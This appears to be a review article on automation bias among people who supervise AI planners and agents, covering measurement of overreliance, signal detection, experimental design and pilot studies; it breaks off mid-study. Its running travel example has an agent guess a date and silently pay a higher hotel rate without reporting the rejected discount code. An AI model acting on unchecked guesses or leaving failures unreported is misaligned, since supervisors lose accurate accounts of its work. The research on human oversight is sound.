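# Automation bias in the supervision of AI planners, and whether showing uncertainty reduces overreliance

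## What supervising an AI planner involves and how automation bias enters

Automation bias is people's tendency to use an automated system's output instead of finding and weighing information themselves. Psychologists described it in the 1990s, when cockpit computers had begun to calculate routes and diagnose faults for pilots. It has since become a wider concern in artificial intelligence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links it to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

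People who supervise AI planners are now among those most exposed to automation bias. An AI planner is a system that chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal and may also carry them out. Examples include software that routes unmanned vehicles and language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to search the web, send email or make payments. A supervisor approves, watches, corrects or stops the planner. A common proposal for helping supervisors is to have the planner show how uncertain it is. This might help them tell sound plans from flawed ones, or it might only make them more cautious or more compliant. The effect depends a good deal on how supervision goes wrong.

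### A travel plan and the supervisor's three jobs

A planner's output consists of a goal, a list of steps, the assumptions behind them and, if the planner also carries out the plan, its actions. The assumptions are usually the hardest part to see.

Suppose a researcher is invited to a two-day workshop in Lisbon in May. She asks a language-model agent with access to her email, calendar and payment card to arrange the trip for under €900. The invitation doesn't give the exact dates. The agent finds that last year's workshop opened on 12 May, guesses that this year's will open on the same date, and proposes an eight-step plan.

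| Step | Action | What it rests on | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the invitation for the place and length of the workshop | The email | Nothing to undo |
| 2 | Fix the travel dates: out on 11 May, back on 14 May | A guess that the workshop opens on 12 May | Yes, until step 3 |
| 3 | Buy the flights | The dates in step 2 | No refund |
| 4 | Reserve three nights at the workshop's hotel with the organisers' discount code | The dates in step 2 | Yes, until two days before arrival |
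| 5 | Book a car from the airport | The flight times in step 3 | Yes |
| 6 | Ask colleagues to move a meeting from 12 May to 19 May | The dates in step 2 | Only with a second round of emails |
| 7 | File a travel request with her employer | The prices in steps 3 and 4 | Yes, with a correction |
| 8 | Send the itinerary to the organisers | All the steps before it | No |

The workshop in fact opens on 19 May. The organisers' web page gives the date, and she could find it in a minute.

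The supervisor has to read the plan before it runs and accept, amend or reject it. Then she has to watch it run, comparing what happens with what should happen. If something goes wrong, she has to step in, which may mean stopping the program or finishing the bookings herself.

Monitoring and taking over were already difficult in chemical plants and on flight decks. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly monitoring and taking over, and automation makes people worse at both. Citing earlier vigilance studies, she noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over requires a mental picture of what the process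 is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but someone who has only been monitoring the automation has to act without it.

Her sharpest point is that if a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the human has no good basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. The monitor, she wrote, has "an impossible task". In the travel plan, this argument applies more to the fare than to the date. The traveller cannot realistically verify that the program found the cheapest of several hundred fares, and can at most judge whether the fare looks acceptable. But she can judge the date better than the program can, with very little effort. A supervisor's usefulness depends heavily on whether she focuses on the things she can easily judge better than the program.

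### Following a wrong step, and missing a silent failure

The traveller reads the eight steps, finds them orderly and approves them. She has made a commission error, which means she followed an incorrect automated output even though information available to her contradicted it.

After buying the flights, the program tries to book the hotel. The hotel rejects the discount code because it is valid only in the week of the workshop, so the program drops the code and pays the full rate. The hotel's confirmation email mentions the invalid code, but the traveller does not open it because the program has reported no problem. This is an omission error, a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not point it out. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* made the same kind of error. Their automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before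 it ran aground (Lee and See, 2004, *Trust in Automation*).

The original definition of automation bias, from Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in *Automation Bias* (1998), covers both omission and commission errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People keep using this heuristic, or mental shortcut, because it works most of the time.

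In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which the shortcut both worked and failed for the same people. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button at points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their other instruments were always right.

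Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which it was silent, while students without it missed 0.18. Of the six wrong instructions, aided students followed 3.92 on average, and 23% of them followed all six. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. Calculating from Skitka's averages, aided students gave about eleven more correct responses than unaided students on the 88 events where the aid was right. On the other twelve, aided students responded correctly to fewer than six and unaided students to nearly all.

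These students were doing an unfamiliar, fairly mechanical task that involved no planning, so the rates do not carry over to a booking agent. The study is still relevant to uncertainty displays because the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 or 82% when it was 94%. An accurate statement of its average reliability would have given them a reason to follow it more. They needed to know which particular prompts were wrong, and the gauges on the same screen already showed this.

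### Trust, reliance and complacency

These students' behaviour does not by itself show that they trusted the aid too much, because trust and behaviour can differ. Much of the later evidence makes sense only if the two are kept separate. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or acting on what the system proposes. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as time, effort and other constraints allow.

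A traveller may say on a questionnaire that she distrusts the program but approve its plan anyway, because it is late and she has a lecture to write. Another may think highly of it and still book her own flights. In a review of the research, *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) found that some people reported high trust but chose manual control, while others reported low trust but overused a poor system, particularly when they were busy. A display that changes what supervisors say about a planner therefore may not change what they do with its plans.

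Overreliance is accepting plans or actions that are wrong, as the traveller does when she approves step 2. Underreliance is rejecting plans or actions that are sound, as she would have done by throwing the plan out if the workshop really had opened on 12 May. Researchers measure overreliance as the share of flawed plans accepted and underreliance as the share of sound plans rejected. The distinction goes back to a 1997 paper in which Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which suggests that flagging every step of a plan as doubtful could also lead to disuse. They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for its effect on the people left in charge, and so share some of the blame with the supervisor.

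Researchers use "reliance" in different senses. Drnec and colleagues explain that some human-factors researchers use it only for accepting the absence of an alarm, and use "compliance" for acting on an alarm or recommendation. This distinction is close to the one between omission and commission errors. Work on language models uses "reliance" more broadly. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) count as overreliance both adopting a wrong output and delegating a task that the user should not have delegated. The broad sense suits plans better, because approving a plan usually means both adopting an output and delegating a task.

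A supervisor is complacent when she checks automation less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, she does so less often than she should, and performance suffers. The third part is a problem if researchers infer complacency only from missed errors, because they then define it by the result it is supposed to explain. Some therefore prefer to compare how often a person checks with how often she should. On that view, a traveller who never opens a booking confirmation is complacent even in a month when every booking goes through. Complacency is a poor word for her approval of step 2, because that was a single decision and the term describes how often someone checks.

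The idea of *appropriate* reliance comes from Lee and See, who also distinguish the calibration of trust from its resolution, a difference that discussions of "too much trust" often overlook. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do. (A planner is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual success.) Trust has good resolution when it rises and falls with differences in capability. If the traveller trusts the guessed date exactly as much as the airport car, her trust could be about right on average, for a program that gets most steps right, and still have no resolution. A warning that lowered her trust in all eight steps equally would not fix this.

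### When accepting a wrong plan is reasonable

Some wrong plans are worth accepting, in the sense that a sensible person with the same information would have accepted them too. Checking takes time, and the time has to buy something. Let *p* be the chance that a step is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal it, *L* the loss that the check would then prevent, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

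*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a minute of the traveller's time is worth €1 and a one-minute check always catches an error. If a guessed date is wrong one time in four and a wrong date costs €400, checking step 2 saves €100 on average. If the car company has the wrong terminal one time in two hundred and the mistake costs €30, checking step 5 saves 15 cents on average. She should therefore check the date but not the terminal. If the car then goes to the wrong terminal, she will have accepted a flawed step, but her decision not to check it was still reasonable.

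Acceptance becomes a bias when it no longer depends on these quantities. A traveller who approves step 2 as readily as step 5, because the program proposed both in the same even tone, is trusting the source instead of judging the proposal. A single bad approval is not enough to establish this bias, which requires a pattern of approvals and a standard to compare it with, such as the unaided group in Skitka's experiment or the rate of checking that the stakes would justify. Measured overreliance is broader than automation bias because it counts every flawed plan that a supervisor accepts, including those that were not worth her time to check.

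However, the traveller acts on her own estimate of *p*. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly describe reliance as depending on how correct people think the model is, how correct they think they would be themselves, and what they expect to gain or lose. If the program printed "12 May" without marking it as a guess, her estimate may have been reasonable given what she could see, and the fault lies largely in how the plan presented the date. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" on similar grounds. They argue that it suggests a cause and so steers organisations towards training and new procedures, which do not address all the ways in which computer support leads people into error. The term is too established to drop, but it is safest to use it only for the behaviour and leave the cause open.

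### When the planner also acts

Most of the classic experiments tested aids that advised people while they acted. Supervising an AI planner is more like the *Royal Majesty* case and Bainbridge's process plants, where people monitored automation that did the work. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's essay, applies Bainbridge's argument to office workers who watch AI agents. Watching gives people fewer chances to question a detail than doing the work themselves. A traveller who makes her own bookings types the date into the airline's form and again into the hotel's, and can question it each time, but she loses those chances when a program does the typing.

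Errors also compound. If a plan has eight independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, the whole plan has about a 66% chance of being right; with fifty steps, the chance is under 8%. The steps in the travel plan are not independent. A single guess spoils the six steps that follow it, including step 6, which moves the traveller's meeting onto the opening day of the workshop, but a single check would have protected all six. By step 4 the evidence was also harder to find, because the program had worked around the rejected code. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industry, where automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control.

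Some actions cannot be undone. A wrong date can simply be corrected before step 3, but after that the mistake costs the fare. Stopping the program is not always safe either. Bainbridge distinguished processes that an operator can simply shut down from those, like an aircraft in flight, that someone has to stabilise first. A half-executed plan can also need stabilising, for example when flights are paid for and colleagues are rearranging their week but no room is booked. A traveller who steps in then must first work out what the program has and has not done.

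Finally, a planner gives its supervisor more to check. An adviser that recommends one flight requires one decision. The travel program could require eight, and an agent working through a long task could require hundreds, nearly all about harmless actions. This creates a risk of approval fatigue, in which a person scrutinizes requests less after answering many of them. Bainbridge thought that a person could follow a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer used methods and a pace the person could keep up with, even if that made it less efficient. Plants had tried to force operators to pay attention by making them write down readings at intervals, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

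## Measuring overreliance on plans

A supervisor's approval rate is the easiest thing to measure, but it does not by itself indicate overreliance. Suppose Ana, Beth and Clara each review 200 plans and approve 194 of them, or 97%. Ana receives six flawed plans and rejects exactly those six. Beth also receives six flawed plans, but she approves them all and rejects six sound ones. Clara receives 20 flawed plans and rejects four of them, along with two sound plans. Ana therefore accepts 0% of the flawed plans she receives, Beth 100% and Clara 80%.

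Research on AI advice often uses the agreement fraction, a measure similar to the approval rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of a person's decisions that match the system's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which eight reported agreement and 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. Accuracy is misleading when flaws are rare. If one plan in ten is flawed, a supervisor who approves every plan without reading it is right 90% of the time.

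A useful measure has to separate the flawed plans from the sound ones, which gives four outcomes.

| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan | Overreliance: the flaw goes through | She stops the flaw |
| Sound plan | The work goes ahead as it should | Underreliance: good work goes to waste |

Researchers need the rates of both overreliance and underreliance, because a supervisor can bring the first down to zero by rejecting everything.

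Measuring overreliance on plans requires extra counting rules. A supervisor can amend a plan as well as accept or reject it, and an amendment should count as a rejection only if it removes the flaw. Researchers must also choose a unit to count. The traveller's guess about 12 May spoiled six later steps, so counting by step would count one oversight as seven. Someone other than the supervisor also has to decide which plans are flawed. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by outcomes, but a plan's outcome may take days or weeks to appear, and it depends partly on luck, since a strike can ruin a good itinerary. Experimenters can avoid relying on outcomes by using seeded errors, which are flaws they put in plans on purpose.

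### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Overreliance can fall because a supervisor has become better at recognising flawed plans, or because she now rejects more plans, whether flawed or not. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

The theory assumes that every plan arouses some suspicion. Flawed plans arouse more on average, but the levels of suspicion overlap because some flawed plans look tidy and some sound ones look odd. The supervisor rejects a plan when her suspicion passes a certain level, called her response criterion, *c*. Her sensitivity, *d'*, is how much more suspicion flawed plans arouse on average than sound ones, measured in standard deviations.

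Let *H* be the share of flawed plans she rejects and *F* the share of sound plans she rejects. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Then

*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A *d'* of zero means that a supervisor rejects flawed and sound plans equally often. A high *c* means she rejects a plan only when she is very suspicious of it.

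### Two hundred plans with and without a display

Suppose Clara now reviews another 200 plans, again with 20 flawed ones, using a display that shows how uncertain the planner is.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans rejected, of 20 | 4 (20%) | 10 (50%) |
| Flawed plans accepted (overreliance) | 16 (80%) | 10 (50%) |
| Sound plans rejected, of 180 (underreliance) | 2 (1.1%) | 16 (8.9%) |
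| Correct decisions, of 200 | 182 (91%) | 174 (87%) |
| *d'* | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| *c* | 1.56 | 0.67 |

Without the display, *z*(20%) is −0.84 and *z*(1.1%) is −2.29, so *d'* is about 1.45. With it, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(8.9%) is −1.35, so *d'* is about 1.35. Clara has become more cautious but no better at telling flawed plans from sound ones, though an article that reported only overreliance could present the fall from 80% to 50% as a large success. If she had been strict enough to catch the same ten flawed plans without the display, then under the model she would have rejected about 13 sound plans instead of 16. Asking her to be stricter would therefore have worked at least as well as the display.

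The drop in *d'* is not evidence of harm either, because with only 20 flawed plans in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5, five times the difference itself. There is no sign of better discrimination, but a modest gain or loss could easily go undetected.

Extra caution may still be justified. Clara stops six more flawed plans and rejects 14 more sound ones, which is worthwhile if letting a flawed plan through does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. It easily does when the flawed plan would book non-refundable flights and rejecting a sound one means a few minutes of replanning. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the best criterion depends on how common flaws are and on the harm or benefit of each outcome. But an employer can ask for caution without buying a display,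 so the case for showing uncertainty rests mainly on raising *d'*.

The formulas assume that supervisors' suspicion varies as much among flawed plans as among sound ones. If it doesn't, changing the criterion alone can shift *d'* slightly. Researchers can check this assumption by having supervisors rate their suspicion on a scale, which shows the trade-off between *H* and *F* at several levels of strictness.

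Clara's numbers are invented, but similar shifts have appeared in experiments. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor *d'* differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and the shift was largest in the group that also saw explanations and uncertainty cues. Because the explanations and cues were shown together, their effects can't be separated. Each person made only 20 judgements, so a real difference in *d'* could have gone undetected.

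Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that overseers became more suspicious instead, though these overseers were five language models, not people. The models checked restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and could always see the review that exposed the error. When the recommendation came with a longer account of how carefully the assistant had checked it, the models still caught 99 to 100% of the errors but rejected more correct recommendations. The most susceptible model rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58%.

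### Decisions before and after advice

The four-outcome table does not show what the supervisor would have done on her own. If the traveller already believed that the workshop opened on 12 May, the program did not mislead her, but her approval of the plan still counts as overreliance in the table. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking people to decide both before and after they see the advice. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw the verdict of an AI that was 86% accurate, and judged again.

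They calculate two measures from the cases where the person and the AI at first disagreed and one of them was right:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept her own answer, out of all cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

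Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfectly discerning person would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the advice, because a person who then keeps that answer may or may not have relied on the advice.

Like *H* and *F*, the two measures have to be read together, since an intervention can improve one while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw feature-based explanations, which means they were more compliant. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment in which 126 people classified images, explanations alongside confidence scores had the opposite effect. People resisted wrong advice more often but also accepted right advice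 less often, much as happened with Clara.

An overall score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people distinguish right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people could tell the two apart.

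Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging each case by whether the AI turned out to be right. Suppose a supervisor and a planner disagree about 100 dates. The planner is right about 70 and she is right about the other 30, but she cannot tell which are which. Her best policy is to follow the planner every time, but this gives her a relative self-reliance of zero, the worst possible score.

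Guo and colleagues instead compare a person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They split the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. They calculate the second loss by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI as often as the person does. The split resembles the one between criterion and sensitivity, but it measures both in payoff, so a serious mistake counts for more than a trivial one. The calculation requires knowing how well an ideal decision-maker could have done, which is feasible for hotel reviews but much harder for an eight-step trip.

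None of these before-and-after methods suits plans well. A supervisor does not normally write her own itinerary before reading the planner's, and making her do so would defeat most of the purpose of having a planner. It might also change the behavior researchers are trying to measure, because someone who has just looked up the date of a workshop is more likely to notice a wrong date in the plan. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed recorded participants' decisions both before and after the advice. Much of the evidence on appropriate reliance therefore comes from a procedure that people who approve plans rarely follow. A reasonable compromise is to ask supervisors for one or two key facts, such as the date and the budget, before they see the plan, and to do this for only a small sample of plans.

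### Why trust questionnaires are no substitute

A questionnaire is much easier to run than these methods, but trust scores can miss large differences in behaviour. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), 57 people audited alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. One group saw only the system's verdict, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot about the same evidence. Average trust was almost identical for the chatbot and the dashboard, at 4.23 and 4.20. Relative self-reliance was 0.11 with the chatbot and 0.29 with the dashboard, compared with 0.57 for people who saw only the verdict.

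These figures are rough because each group had only about 19 people, only six of the 20 alerts carried a wrong verdict, and relative self-reliance counts only those of the six that a participant had first judged correctly. The statistical tests also compared all three groups at once, not the chatbot with the dashboard. But the trust ratings alone would have given no reason to suspect a problem.

Larger correlations between attitude and behaviour still leave most of the variation in behaviour unexplained. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers about how far they relied on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, and so accounted for about 18% of the variation. How often people follow advice also doesn't show whether they were right to follow it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou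 and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Merritt et al. that found no evidence that people who adjusted their trust to an aid's changing reliability were better at spotting its failures.

Trust questionnaires usually ask about the system as a whole, whereas overreliance concerns particular plans, so a rating of "4 out of 5" cannot be sorted into the four outcomes. Trust ratings are useful for explaining behaviour that researchers have already measured, for example whether people ignored a display because they disliked it.

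### What a fair test of a display requires

A fair test randomly assigns supervisors to two groups, gives both the same plans with the same seeded errors, and shows the uncertainty display to only one group. The control group is essential because people who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than usual. It is also worth adding a third group that sees the display with its values shuffled among the plans, so that a high uncertainty score carries no information. If this group rejects as many plans as the group with the real display, the display works as a general warning.

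The seeded errors should resemble the planner's real ones in kind and frequency. Supervisors should be able to detect some of them from information they can reach, such as the date on the organisers' web page, because a flaw nobody could find reveals little about vigilance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between having access to the cues to a problem and noticing them, and a display might help with either. Supervisors should also give a reason when they reject a plan. If Clara rejects the Lisbon trip because she dislikes the hotel, she has stopped a flawed plan only by luck. Chen and colleagues recorded reasons and found that in 98% of catches, the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation violated.

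Some flawed plans must carry high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues did this in their audit, which included both confident wrong verdicts and hesitant right ones. The mix should match how often the real planner is confidently wrong, because supervisors would be sensible to ignore a display whose scores were meaningless. Researchers should then report detection rates separately for flawed plans that the display marked as doubtful and those it did not. Suppose the display had marked 12 of Clara's 20 flawed plans as doubtful, and she rejected nine of those and one of the other eight. Her total is still ten, but her detection rate on the unmarked flaws has dropped from 20% to about 13%, a possible sign that she now reads the display instead of the plan.

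Sessions need to be long enough for habits to form. Benk and Miller's participants took a median of 35 minutes, and even then the people who received recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their threshold between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. A supervisor who approves plans every day for a month has far longer to develop such habits. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow reliance as it develops. They also found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, who have little to lose from a bad decision.

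Time is the second outcome to measure. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people given a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds per puzzle, and people who explored the evidence without one took 48.5. An extra 20 seconds on each of 200 plans adds up to more than an hour. If a display improves detection but adds that hour, a fair test would compare its users with supervisors who spend the same extra hour reading plans without it. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording what people open and check, which helps to show where the time went.

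Researchers should also decide in advance which participants to exclude. Zhang and colleagues excluded four of their 36 participants for scoring below 50% on difficult trials where a generally reliable aid was wrong, which they took as a sign of inattention. In a study of overreliance, this rule would remove the people who overrely most, though it may be sensible in a study of how efficiently people process information.

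### How few errors each participant meets

At realistic error rates, such tests need many participants. Suppose a display reduces overreliance from 80% to 70%. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 290 decisions on flawed plans in each group. The number of participants depends on how many flawed plans each one sees. The following figures are for a session of 50 plans.

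| Share of plans that are flawed | Flawed plans per person | People per group | Plans reviewed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 58 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 116 | 5,800 |
| 2% | 1 | 290 | 14,500 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 580 | 29,000 |

If 1% of plans were flawed and the flaws fell at random, about 60% of participants would see no flawed plan. The sample sizes in the table are also too low, because they treat every decision as independent, while a careless person is likely to be careless repeatedly. If one person's decisions on flawed plans correlate at 0.2, the study in the top row needs about 105 people instead of 58.

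Detecting an improvement in discrimination takes even more data. An increase of 0.3 in *d'* would let Clara catch 29% of flawed plans instead of 20% without rejecting any more sound ones. With one plan in ten flawed, detecting that increase requires about 580 decisions on flawed plans in each group, twice as many as in the table. A study large enough to detect a drop in overreliance may therefore be too small to show whether supervisors got better at telling flawed plans from sound ones.

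Individual scores are nearly worthless at these rates. Someone who sees two flawed plans can reject neither, one or both, and *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual correction, found for instance in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of plans. The three possible rates become 17%, 50% and 83%, but the person's *d'* still differs by 1.9 between the lowest and the highest. A better method is to analyse everyone's decisions together in a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between plans.

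Experimenters usually avoid the problem by making errors common. In experiments by Benk and Miller and by Nguyen and colleagues, the AI was wrong in 30% of cases. Zhang and colleagues' more reliable aid was wrong 18% of the time over 400 trials, so each participant saw about 72 wrong suggestions. Frequent errors produce plenty of data, but people who see one every few minutes have good reason to stay alert and may never form the habit of approving. A better solution is to seed a few errors into supervisors' ordinary work over several weeks, with someone ready to stop each flawed plan before it does any damage.

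Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people overseeing high-risk systems to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking compliance. An auditor can use a checklist of items such as whether the overseer has received training and has a stop button, or can test whether overseers detect and override errors. The checklist takes little effort but may pass oversight that does not work. The test is more informative, but its results may not apply in another setting, and it may have to be repeated after a system update or a change of staff.

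## Approving a plan before it runs

To plan the Lisbon trip herself, the traveller would have had to look up when the workshop opened. The agent's plan gave a date, and she only had to decide whether anything in the plan looked wrong.

### How a proposed plan shapes its own review

Someone reviewing a trip plan reads it from step 1 in the planner's order, so her attention goes to what the planner wrote down. If she were planning the trip herself, she would start with what she needed to find out, such as when the workshop opens. The organisers' web page isn't in any of the eight steps, so she will consult it only if she thinks of it herself.

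The plan also narrows her search for alternatives. She may wonder whether a later flight on 11 May would be cheaper, but all the obvious variations on the plan keep that date. The trip she needs is a week later, and to find it she would have to question a step she has no particular reason to doubt.

She then judges the steps by whether they look reasonable, and they do. The flight lands the evening before the workshop, the hotel nights match the flights, and the car meets the plane. This consistency is no evidence that the date is right, because the agent derived all the other bookings from that date and they would fit together just as well if it were in the wrong week.

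Only a check against something outside the plan would reveal the error, and checking takes much more work than reading. She can read eight steps in under a minute. To check one assumption, she has to notice that it is an assumption, work out where the answer might be, go there and compare. Some interfaces list a plan's assumptions, so she doesn't have to spot them herself. If she checked every step this way, having the planner make the bookings would save her little or no work.

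If this account is right, people who are given a plan should explore fewer alternatives than people who make their own. They should do better when the plan is good, but sometimes accept flaws they would otherwise have avoided. An experiment with airline pilots tested these predictions long before language-model agents existed.

### Pilots and the computer's route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four cases in which bad weather lay across the route of an aircraft already in the air. The pilots, who had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying behind them, had to decide what the aircraft should do. Each used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots to a version:

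- With the sketching version, pilots drew routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and altitude.
- With the on-request version, they could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain.
- With the automatic version, the computer proposed a route as soon as the case opened. Pilots could still request other routes or draw their own.

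All three groups had access to the same weather data. The table shows how many pilots out of ten chose the computer's route or, in cases 2 and 4, a route on the same side of the storm.

| Case | The computer's route | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | The most efficient | At most 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Slightly faster, but on the side towards which the storm was moving | 5 | 5 | 7 |

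Case 1 shows most clearly that a proposal narrows the search. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, but four of the ten sketching pilots first planned routes on both sides of it, while none of the other 20 did. The sketching pilots also tended to give the storm more room. Because they had to build the route one leg at a time, they zoomed in where the shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm, and some remarked that the storm might move further north than predicted. Most pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine. This did no harm because the computer's route was reasonable.

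In case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer automatically suggested a poor route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown and merged. It suggested this route because its search treated the forecast as certain. A route further west was better, but four of the ten pilots in the automatic group accepted the suggestion, compared with three in the on-request group and one in the sketching group.

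Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group still worked out more than one kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several considered the western route but ruled it out because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then went back to the computer's route without examining the weather around it as critically, though one said afterwards that he preferred the western route. They treated the computer's suggestion as the default, to be kept unless an alternative proved better. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for what happened, and Alberdi et al. later argued much the same.

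The numbers in case 3 are small. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in a longer account of the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", which means four pilots instead of one. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, and Fisher's exact test on their counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.30, so chance could easily have produced it. The statistical evidence that a proposal changes how people review it comes mostly from case 1. Case 3 is more valuable for the pilots' spoken comments, which show how a careful person can end up with a bad plan.

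Pilots who sketched routes without the computer's suggestions also made errors. In case 2, four of them flew south of the storm, into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots had never looked at the wind display. In case 3, one arrived at the poor eastern route unaided, by choosing each leg without considering the whole route, and another flew so far around the storm that he used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Withholding the computer's proposals would therefore have replaced some errors with others, though flying eight extra minutes is much less serious than flying between two thunderstorms.

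Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, report on 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, and 30 pilots. They conclude that a computer's suggestion that arrives early in people's own thinking can influence how they assess the situation and evaluate alternatives. This is an argument for letting supervisors form a view before they see the plan, but the pilots' results in case 3 offer little direct support for it. The on-request and automatic versions differed mainly in when the suggestion appeared, yet only one more pilot accepted the poor route with the automatic version.

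Experienced planners don't accept everything a computer proposes. According to the magazine Aerospace America, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from Flyways, an AI route planner, during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. Flyways suggests improvements while dispatchers are planning a route, so they can treat their own route as the default and switch only if the computer's is better. But the acceptance rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the dispatchers rejected the right suggestions.

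### Trusting and editing a language model's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied how people approve plans for everyday tasks written by a language model. They recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed an attention check and four who produced mostly low-quality plans. Each participant worked on six tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT. The agent wrote a numbered plan for each task, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment, such as setting an alarm.

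The experiment had a 2 by 2 design. About half the participants could edit the plan before it ran, while the rest had to accept it unchanged. About half of each set could also approve or correct each action during the run, while the others received the finished result. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

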